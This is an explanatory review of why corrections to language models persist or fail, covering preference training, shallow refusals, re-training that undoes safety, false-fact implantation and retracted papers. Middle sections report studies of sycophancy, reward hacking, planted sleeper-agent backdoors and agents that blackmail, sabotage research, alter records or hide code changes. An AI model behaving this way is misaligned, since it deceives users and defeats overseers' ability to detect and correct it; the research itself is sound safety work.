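*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. To correct flattery, a developer would pick prompts that tend to produce it, such as requests for an opinion on a business plan. A second network, the reward model, then learns to score each answer to fit people's choices. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Finally, the language model writes new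 answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it learned from, so the developer also penalizes the language model for moving too far from where it started. Training tries to maximize

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. For each prompt, the best possible result is

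new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues used this result to build direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same solution but trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

### Why a bad answer never quite disappears

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt badly 20% of the time. Every good answer gets the same reward, and every bad answer gets a reward 4β lower. The odds of a bad answer start at 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by e^(−4), or about 0.018, which lowers them to about 0.0046, or a probability of about 0.5%. A service that answered a million such prompts would still give about 4,600 bad answers.

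A larger penalty makes bad answers rarer, but no finite penalty eliminates them. The result also depends on how often the model answered badly before training. On a prompt that it initially answers badly 90% of the time, the same penalty reduces the rate of bad answers to 14%.

The formula describes the best result for prompts used in training. The objective sets no target for other prompts, so the outcome depends on how far the weight changes carry over to them. If the changes do not carry over at all, the model still answers badly 20% of the time.

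Small preferences can have large effects. If β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.4 (4β) means that people prefer the good answer only about 60% of the time, yet that is enough to reduce bad answers from 20% to 0.5%. Training amplifies mistakes in the reward model in the same way. If the reward model scores answers with some odd habit 0.2 higher than answers without it, the habit could grow from 1% of answers to about 7%.

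### What changes inside the model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied what this training does to the weights of a small model, GPT2-medium. Each feed-forward layer adds together many stored lists of numbers, called value vectors, and the text so far determines how much each one contributes. The researchers found that some of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities. They then used DPO on about 6,000 pairs of continuations to train the model to prefer harmless continuations over toxic ones.

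On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the training had barely changed any part of the model, including the toxic value vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had combined to shift the model's internal state so that it activated those vectors less. Altering a few weights directly, without further training, returned toxicity to 0.458, so the model could still produce the behaviour that training had suppressed.

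Lee and colleagues suspect that the divergence penalty is responsible, because it discourages large changes, but they did not test this by training without it. Their training only halved the toxicity score, and their model was far smaller than current assistants, so these results don't show that heavier training would leave as much behind.

### Corrections that act on the first few words

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that this training mostly changed how answers begin in two older models. On a test of 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

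The researchers then made the version without safety training start its answers with a refusal. It had given harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when each answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look almost completely safe after learning little more than an opening phrase. Qi and colleagues also compared each model's two versions token by token on harmful answers. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

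The way developers collect training examples helps explain this. Human-feedback training scores answers that the model writes itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful text that would have followed, so training rarely penalizes that text. Human-written examples don't fill this gap, because people rarely write an answer that starts out harmful and then turns back. Tsui gave a similar explanation for why models leave their own errors uncorrected.

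Some training methods correct only the opening words of an answer, but developers can use others that extend the correction further. Qi and colleagues did this with examples that start with unsafe text and then return to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, in all three models tested. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

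### Whether models drift back

A finished model's weights don't change while people use it, so use alone cannot weaken a correction made in training. The correction can weaken when the developer, or someone else with access to the weights, trains the model again.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained copies of Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The copies with the most safety training started out safest, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline slowed as the models approached their original behaviour. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

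Ji and colleagues call this tendency elasticity and compare it to springs. In their theory, new training disturbs what a model learned from each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. If the original training text were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, new training would disturb the safety behaviour about 1,000 times as much as what the model learned from the original text. But the proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learned from all the datasets together, whereas developers add safety training at the end.

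The experiments are more convincing than the theory, but the researchers trained the models directly towards the opposite behaviour, so the results do not show that ordinary further training would have the same effect. The researchers also report that it was easier to train a model back towards an earlier version of itself than forwards to a later one. This held in all 27 comparisons, although in one the training errors were almost equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The earlier versions may also have written more predictable answers.

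By contrast, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents kept their safety training when later trained to be more helpful. The study used one training method and one benchmark, and it gives ineffective helpfulness training as a possible explanation for the result.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with the developer's instruction and human-feedback training and one without. After several kinds of further training, sycophancy grew by 19.8% in the version without this training and fell by 0.2% in the version with it. The developer's training did not give the same protection against reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), which changed by similar amounts in both versions.

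### Misbehaviour that returns in some contexts

A correction can also work in one kind of conversation and fail in another. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that deceptive behaviour they had planted in models could persist through safety training. Because the behaviour was planted, the result does not show whether faults that arise by accident would persist in the same way.

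In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after a model learned to reward hack on coding tasks, it began to misbehave more broadly, though it had not been directly trained to do so. After human-feedback training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it used tools to carry out work.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in more detail in *Conditional misalignment*. Earlier, Betley and others had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair such models by fine-tuning them on up to 10,000 ordinary, harmless chats. This method is simpler than human-feedback training, but developers use it for the same purpose.

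The test had eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", each asked 100 times in each of three training runs. After 10,000 chats, the repaired GPT-4o models gave almost no malicious answers. But when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) included an instruction to answer as a Python string, the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%. A model without the insecure-code training gave no malicious answers under that prompt.

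A rate of 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400, so the repair had removed nearly all the misbehaviour the test could detect. Mixing good examples with bad ones hid far more misbehaviour. When the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats, the Python prompt produced malicious answers 22.3% of the time in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, so a developer who ran only the standard test would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

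The subject of a conversation can have the same effect as its format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no malicious answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Developers can create a similar problem by training a model on situations that resemble their own tests. Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas like those in its test of agentic misalignment, which checks whether an agent will take harmful actions such as blackmail. The model misbehaved less on the test but did no better in a separate set of automated audits. The company considers this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on documents that describe the model's principles and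 the reasons for them did improve its behaviour in other situations.

After reporting substantial progress on the blackmail tests, Anthropic published later work on failures in simulated deployments. In these simulations, agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for the user. Good results on the blackmail tests did not rule out these failures, which may be separate faults rather than remnants of the old one.

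### Cases where retraining worked

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a small amount of training could repair much the same fault. They took a GPT-4o model that had become malicious after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers to 44 prompts about other subjects fell to 0.1%, because of a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of training on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

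This is probably because much of the misbehaviour had a common cause. Wang and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal state, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on insecure code had made it more active. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the faulty models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found features with similar effects in four open-weight models. If one feature produces many kinds of misbehaviour, correcting the misbehaviour in one subject should also reduce it in others.

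The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment. Results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest that prompts resembling the insecure-code training might have revealed more of this misalignment.

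Varied training tasks also help. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) generated large batches of tasks that a model could complete without breaking a rule, but in which it could earn more reward by breaking one. Models trained to respect the rules also did so in new tasks and with new wording, and adapted when given wider permissions. Models trained only for task reward learned to break the rules, and broke them in new tasks too.

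Another approach, inoculation prompting, aims to prevent the fault from spreading. During training, the developer adds an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general trait. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models trained to reward hack with such prompts scored about as well on misalignment tests as models that had never learned to reward hack.

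Dubiński and colleagues found that these models could still misbehave when a later prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself. Only the exact training instruction then brought the misbehaviour back, in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when the model had learned from another model's answers. This is mildly encouraging for human-feedback training, which usually relies on the model's own answers too, but learning from its own answers did not reliably help every model they tested.

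### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The sycophancy came from human-feedback training itself. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

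OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The new model did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions.

The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

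The system prompt left the faulty weights in place and relied on an instruction to counteract them. The rollback restored the weights from before the update, which removed everything the update had taught. The previous version may still have been sycophantic, however. OpenAI describes its answers only as "more balanced", and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The company did not publish measurements of sycophancy in either version.

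### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

Several generations of OpenAI's models had a habit of mentioning goblins. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI meant the reward for this personality to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

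Responses under the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, that is nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. But during training, mentions of goblins increased by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks later training helped to spread the habit, because it reused answers the models had written, some of which mentioned goblins. This unwanted habit carried over easily from one kind of prompt to another, which the patches described earlier often failed to do.

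OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's output. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, except when the animal is relevant. The habit was evidently still in the weights, because OpenAI also published a way to switch the instruction off for users who wanted the goblins back.

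### Rolling back or patching

A rollback is the more dependable correction when a recent update caused the fault and the developer still has the earlier version. It also discards the update's improvements and doesn't repair the cause, so the fault will probably return if the developer trains the next version with the same rewards and data. It makes sense to use a system prompt to limit the harm for the first few hours, then restore the earlier version, and then correct the reward or the data and retrain from that version.

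If the fault goes back several versions or comes from the original training text, there may be no version without it to restore. The developer then has to patch the model or train a new one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) explores an option between the two, in which a newly initialized model learns to imitate one whose unwanted abilities have been suppressed. The new model starts without the old weights, but training it takes far more compute than a patch.

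A correction is more likely to hold if its training prompts cover the situations where the fault first appeared, along with agent tasks, different formats and different subjects. The training should also include answers that start badly and then recover. The developer should hold some of these situations back to test the result, because good behaviour on prompts similar to the training prompts is only weak evidence of good behaviour on other prompts.

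## Supplying a replacement explanation

People usually rely less on an error when a correction includes a replacement explanation than when it only retracts the error. If models respond the same way, a user could strengthen a correction by adding what really happened. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving a language model a story like the warehouse fire and comparing the two kinds of correction. Park and colleagues come closest, but they withdrew reasons without offering new ones.

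Supplying a replacement cause may or may not help a model drop a withdrawn one. Models learn from human writing, in which a cause usually follows a report of a disaster. If the withdrawn cause is the only one in the context, a model may still be most likely to give it when asked for a cause, and a second cause would provide an alternative. But many of the models that Park and colleagues tested gave up conclusions too readily, so a retraction alone might be enough.

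### The missing experiment

The experiment would need new stories. The models' training text presumably includes papers about the warehouse fire story, so a model's answers might draw on those papers' descriptions of what the story is designed to test.

Suppose a greenhouse loses all its tomato plants overnight. An early message reports that the heater failed. A later one reports that an engineer checked the log and found that the heater had run normally all night. A third message can add that a worker mistakenly sprayed the plants with weedkiller.

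In the four main conditions, the model reads nothing about a heater failure, reads about the failure without a correction, reads about the failure and its retraction, or reads about the failure, its retraction and the weedkiller. Two more conditions would separate the effect of the retraction from that of the new cause, which the warehouse-fire experiments did not do. Neutral messages would keep all the stories the same length. The percentages in the table are invented.

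| Condition | Heater failure | Retraction | Weedkiller | Answers that rely on the heater failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never told | no | no | no | 10 |
| Uncorrected | yes | no | no | 70 |
| Retracted | yes | yes | no | 40 |
| Retracted with another cause | yes | yes | yes | 14 |
| Both causes, no retraction | yes | no | yes | 25 |
| Other cause only | no | no | yes | 3 |

The residual influence after the bare retraction is (40 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 0.5. For the replacement explanation, the last two rows are the right comparison, because the model also read about the weedkiller in those conditions. They give (14 − 3) / (25 − 3), which is again 0.5. Using only the first four conditions would give (14 − 10) / (70 − 10), or about 0.07, and make the correction look almost complete. In this example, the retraction halves the error's influence with or without the new cause, and the new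 cause accounts for the rest of the reduction by competing with the old one.

Knowing which message reduced the wrong answers matters for safety, even if a user who only wants fewer errors might not care. If supplying a new cause works mainly because it competes with the old one, a false cause could work just as well.

The main questions should test downstream reasoning, such as "What should the owner repair before replanting?" and "Why might the insurer refuse to pay?" The direct question is whether the heater failed. Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

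Scorers should count an answer as relying on the error only if it treats the heater as having failed, not if it mentions that the heater worked normally. They should also record how often the model says the cause is unknown, which is the right answer after the bare retraction. To detect over-correction, another version of the story could say that the heater is unsafe for a separate reason, so that the owner should still replace it after the retraction.

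A test needs more than one story, because the warehouse fire story may be unusually likely to produce the effect. It would also help to vary whether the retraction leaves the event unexplained. If the model-updating account holds for language models as well as people, a replacement explanation should help most in stories that mention no other cause.

A strong model might stop naming the heater as the cause after the retraction alone, so supplying a new cause could not reduce the error further. The researchers could then make the task harder by asking for a finished insurance claim in a set format, since models accept more false premises in that kind of work.

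### Training on a world where the claim is true

The closest evidence comes from research on putting false facts into models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of doing this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. Such a description is much closer to an explanation than the single sentence in an ordinary edit.

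The first method put the false fact in the system prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the best one. The second method was AlphaEdit, for which the researchers turned every clause of the description into a separate edit. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on documents written by another model. For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that treated it as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages to make the model less likely to mention the fact where it was irrelevant.

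Slocum and colleagues then measured "belief depth", which is how similarly the model treated an inserted fact and facts from its original training. They tested whether the model used the inserted fact in related tasks, whether it maintained the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representations of the fact resembled those of true statements.

One false fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model used it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. None of these requests mentioned the false fact. The prompts and the documents both made the model apply such facts in related work, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help.

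The researchers tested whether the prompted model and the model trained on documents would keep the false fact when challenged. They warned each model that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that agreed with the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, but the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes defended it by citing supporting details from its training.

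Longer reasoning didn't undo the training either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. It was about as likely to give the false answer after long reasoning as after short. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. This fits the view that models catch their own slips more easily than errors they learned from many sources, although the study did not compare the two kinds of error.

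### What the internal tests found

A linear probe trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the new facts as true and the original facts as false, whether the new facts came from a prompt or from documents. Since the model often abandoned the prompted facts when challenged, a "true" classification from this probe is weak evidence that a fact will last.

In a stricter test, researchers used training to add 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama-3.1-8B. They then used probes to look for any single direction in the model's internal states that separated the false facts from true statements, including the added ones. The probes identified most of the added falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events. These were the most plausible false claims in the study.

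The probe may have picked up the effect of surprised wording rather than disbelief, because the generated documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text did.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Training on documents worked less well for claims that conflict with basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model trained on that claim used the cube law in physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how easily astronomers find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticize a passage that stated the cube law, the model recognized the error. The probability the original model assigned to each false claim was a fairly good predictor of how well the training worked, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests.

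This result is mildly encouraging for correcting errors. A true replacement should usually agree with the model's other knowledge, so it may be easier to teach than a falsehood. But the experiments only measured implanting falsehoods, which is a different task from removing them.

Slocum and colleagues scored whether an answer fitted the new fact better than the old one, and excluded ambiguous answers. But a corrected model also has to stop using the old claim in all the conclusions it supported. The score doesn't measure how much the old claim still influences answers that mostly fit the new one, and this influence can't be calculated without a comparison group that was never told the old claim, which the experiment lacked. The old claims were also true, and the model had presumably met many of them in ordinary text before the experiment. A real error might have come from a few bad documents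 or from thousands, and either way the model may have learned other things that depend on it.

### Explanation, quantity and variety

The comparisons suggest that the documents' success is due more to their variety than to the supporting reasons they contain. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. More varied documents greatly improved performance on indirect questions but made little difference on direct ones.

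The paraphrases drew on the same background and supporting reasons as the varied documents, so the explanation alone can't account for the difference. The varied documents probably helped because they used the fact in many contexts, such as a recipe or an oven manual, though they may also have stated more of its consequences.

Belief in the false facts usually began to form after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and more documents strengthened belief in the least plausible ones. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. For one implausible fact, cutting the set to 2,000 documents while keeping the total amount of training the same reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

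In other comparisons, stating the fact clearly and consistently mattered much more than making the documents look realistic. Replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones made no difference, and neither did removing them. Plain expository text worked less well than the documents, even when the total amount of text was the same.

Pasting the whole description into the system prompt worked less well than using prompts Claude had written to be convincing. This comparison isn't a clean test of explanation, because the researchers had picked the best of 20 prompts. Still, it shows that a full account of why a claim is true doesn't automatically make a model accept it.

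A proper test would start with three copies of a model that had learned an error. One copy would train on documents that deny the error, another on documents that also state the truth, and the third on documents that state the truth and explain it. The three sets would need to match in length, variety of documents and number of statements of the correction. The matched training sets that Tian and Rizoiu used for the bushfire posts would be a good starting point.

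A developer who corrects an error this way should also check that the model doesn't mention the subject too often. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model brought it up when asked for general advice on careers in health policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced the problem. Starting each document with a short tag that the model could see but was not trained to predict reduced it further. The documents cost only about $80 per fact.

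### Teaching the reasons for a behaviour

Developers can also correct unwanted behaviour by teaching a model why another behaviour is better. This differs from a replacement explanation, which gives the cause of an event, but it raises a similar question about whether a model learns more from the right answer with a reason than from the right answer alone.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with situations in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. The researchers generated similar situations, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained the model on them.

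To get responses with more ethical reasoning, they generated another set with extra instructions in the system prompt. One version told the model to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned from the reasoning without seeing the request for it. In a separate dataset, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice.

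| Training examples | Text (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | about 30 | 15 |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The second and third rows are the best available comparison between examples alone and examples with reasons. Both sets contained only good behaviour in similar situations, and the results changed little when the researchers limited every set to 8,000 conversations. The difference between the two rows is large, so the reasoning very likely helped.

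This comparison still does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions may have changed what the model did as well as how it justified its actions. In a sample response from the set with extra reasoning, the model planned to document the dilemma openly and raise its concerns through proper channels. In a sample from the set without the extra instructions, it focused on the situation and its goals. A stricter test would remove the reasons from the better responses, leave the actions unchanged, and train another copy of the model on the result.

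The advice data gives stronger evidence that the lesson carries over to new situations, because the model never had to resist temptation itself during that training. Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of closely matched situations, and it gave better results in a broader automated assessment. But the quality of the advice was crucial. The model had revised each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Choosing a relevant kind of dilemma was evidently not enough, since without that revision the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, close to where it had started.

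Results in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) suggest that reasons may help less as a model moves away from its training material. The paper studied reward models that give reasons for their judgements. Models trained only on which answer people preferred drifted towards superficial reasons, such as comments on general style. Training them on people's reasons as well improved their agreement with those reasons by 12.13% on familiar material, but by only 1.4% on a different kind of material. The paper presents the 1.4% gain as evidence of better generalization, though the gain is small.

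### Training on the text of a specification

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and the researchers did not write them to resemble the blackmail test. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The benefit survived further training. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model, and the versions that had trained on the constitution stayed ahead. This addresses the worry that later training will undo an earlier correction, though here the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

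The study has no matched set of documents that state the same principles without the reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why the stories worked, and think any stories about kind and ethical AI might have done the same. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests they had learned more than the wording. But larger sets of documents probably improved both, so better recall may not have caused the better behaviour.

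The models did not fully adopt parts of the new character. They gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An overseer should therefore ask about the model's own view as well as the character it is supposed to have.

Models recalled the constitution's content less accurately and made up more when the researchers turned the same documents into chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Slocum and colleagues found that chats could implant facts as well as documents if the model also trained on the user's side of the conversation, so the usual practice of training only on the assistant's replies may explain part of the disadvantage.

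OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In October 2026, it reorganized its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. The others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and caring for those affected. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new ways to train models on these values and will share results later. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

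The update is a statement of intent, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison between training on values and training on examples alongside it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the update's new examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases because their answers are overdetermined. If several principles lead to the same answer, a model can learn the answer without learning which principle should take priority when they conflict. Good examples for teaching reasons would include pairs of similar cases that are decided by different reasons.

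### When the new explanation is wrong

Unlike a bare retraction, a replacement explanation can put a new error in place of the first. Suppose the user in the greenhouse example only suspects weedkiller but presents it as the established cause. The model may stop naming the heater as the cause but now recommend disciplining a worker who did nothing wrong. A test that checks only for the old error would count this as a success.

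The new error may also be harder to correct than the old one. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents used supporting details to defend false facts against a critic. Those details came from extensive training, so a single false explanation in a conversation should be much easier to withdraw. Models given their false facts in a prompt often gave them up when challenged. The risk is greater when a developer trains a well-supported but false account into the weights, or when the original training text already contains one.

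People face the same risk when a model supplies the explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), nearly 1,200 people judged whether statements were true, read an AI system's feedback, and could then change their ratings. Deceptive feedback that came with an explanation was more convincing than honest feedback, and it could strengthen belief in false statements. An overseer who asks a model to explain what happened should check the explanation before using it as a correction.

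When the true cause is known, a user should withdraw the old cause and state the new one, with the evidence for it. When it isn't known, the safest correction is probably to say so: "The heater did not fail. Nobody knows yet what killed the plants, so don't assume a cause." This still leaves the event without an explanation, which seems to make retractions fail in people, so it is worth checking the model afterwards with a question that could lead it to assume a cause, such as what the owner should repair first.

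## Keeping a corrected error out of documents and agent memory

An error corrected where it first appeared can remain in summaries, web pages and saved notes. When a model later reads one of these copies, the error returns to its context, often without the correction. Retracted research papers are a good example because journals announce retractions publicly and researchers can check what happened to the copies.

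### Models and retracted papers

In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. The model assessed each paper 30 times. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores.

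The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. Two thirds of its answers were positive. Some of these claims may be true, because journals sometimes retract papers for plagiarism or authorship problems. But the model also accepted at least one claim that other research had disproved more than a decade earlier.

Nobody had asked the model about retractions, so it might have known about them without mentioning them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers and asked directly about retraction. All the papers had been retracted early enough for the retractions to have appeared in the models' training text. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B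 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models' explanations for their correct answers were often wrong.

When the models answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. They apparently relied on the copy they were given, and a copy made before the retraction has no notice on it. They made only 28 false claims of retraction in about 48,800 answers about other papers.

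Chatbots may wrongly list papers as retracted when their author has many retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list, and 50 of his papers that had not been retracted. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly listed almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt.

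### What searching online changes

A model with web access can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but doesn't always do so. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked two questions about its topic, requested a summary, and asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers, while three tools designed for research didn't do so for any. When asked only about the topic, each tool presented between two and eight of the 15 retracted papers without a warning.

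MIT Technology Review found the same problem in June 2025, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The magazine asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. A cofounder of Consensus said its search engine had lacked good retraction data until recently, and the company has since added some.

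A tool may use few retracted papers only because it fails to find them. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so DeepSeek may have used fewer retracted papers because it didn't find them.

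In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay reports that several web-based "deep research" tools flagged a well-publicized retraction. Tay also notes that tools can miss retractions when users upload PDFs. A file saved before the retraction won't contain the retraction notice, and the tool may not look for a newer version.

None of these studies compared the same model with and without web access, so they can't show how much searching helps. Current tools may do better than those of 2025. Searching should help when the tool checks a retraction database or finds the retraction notice, but otherwise it may only make the retracted paper easier to find.

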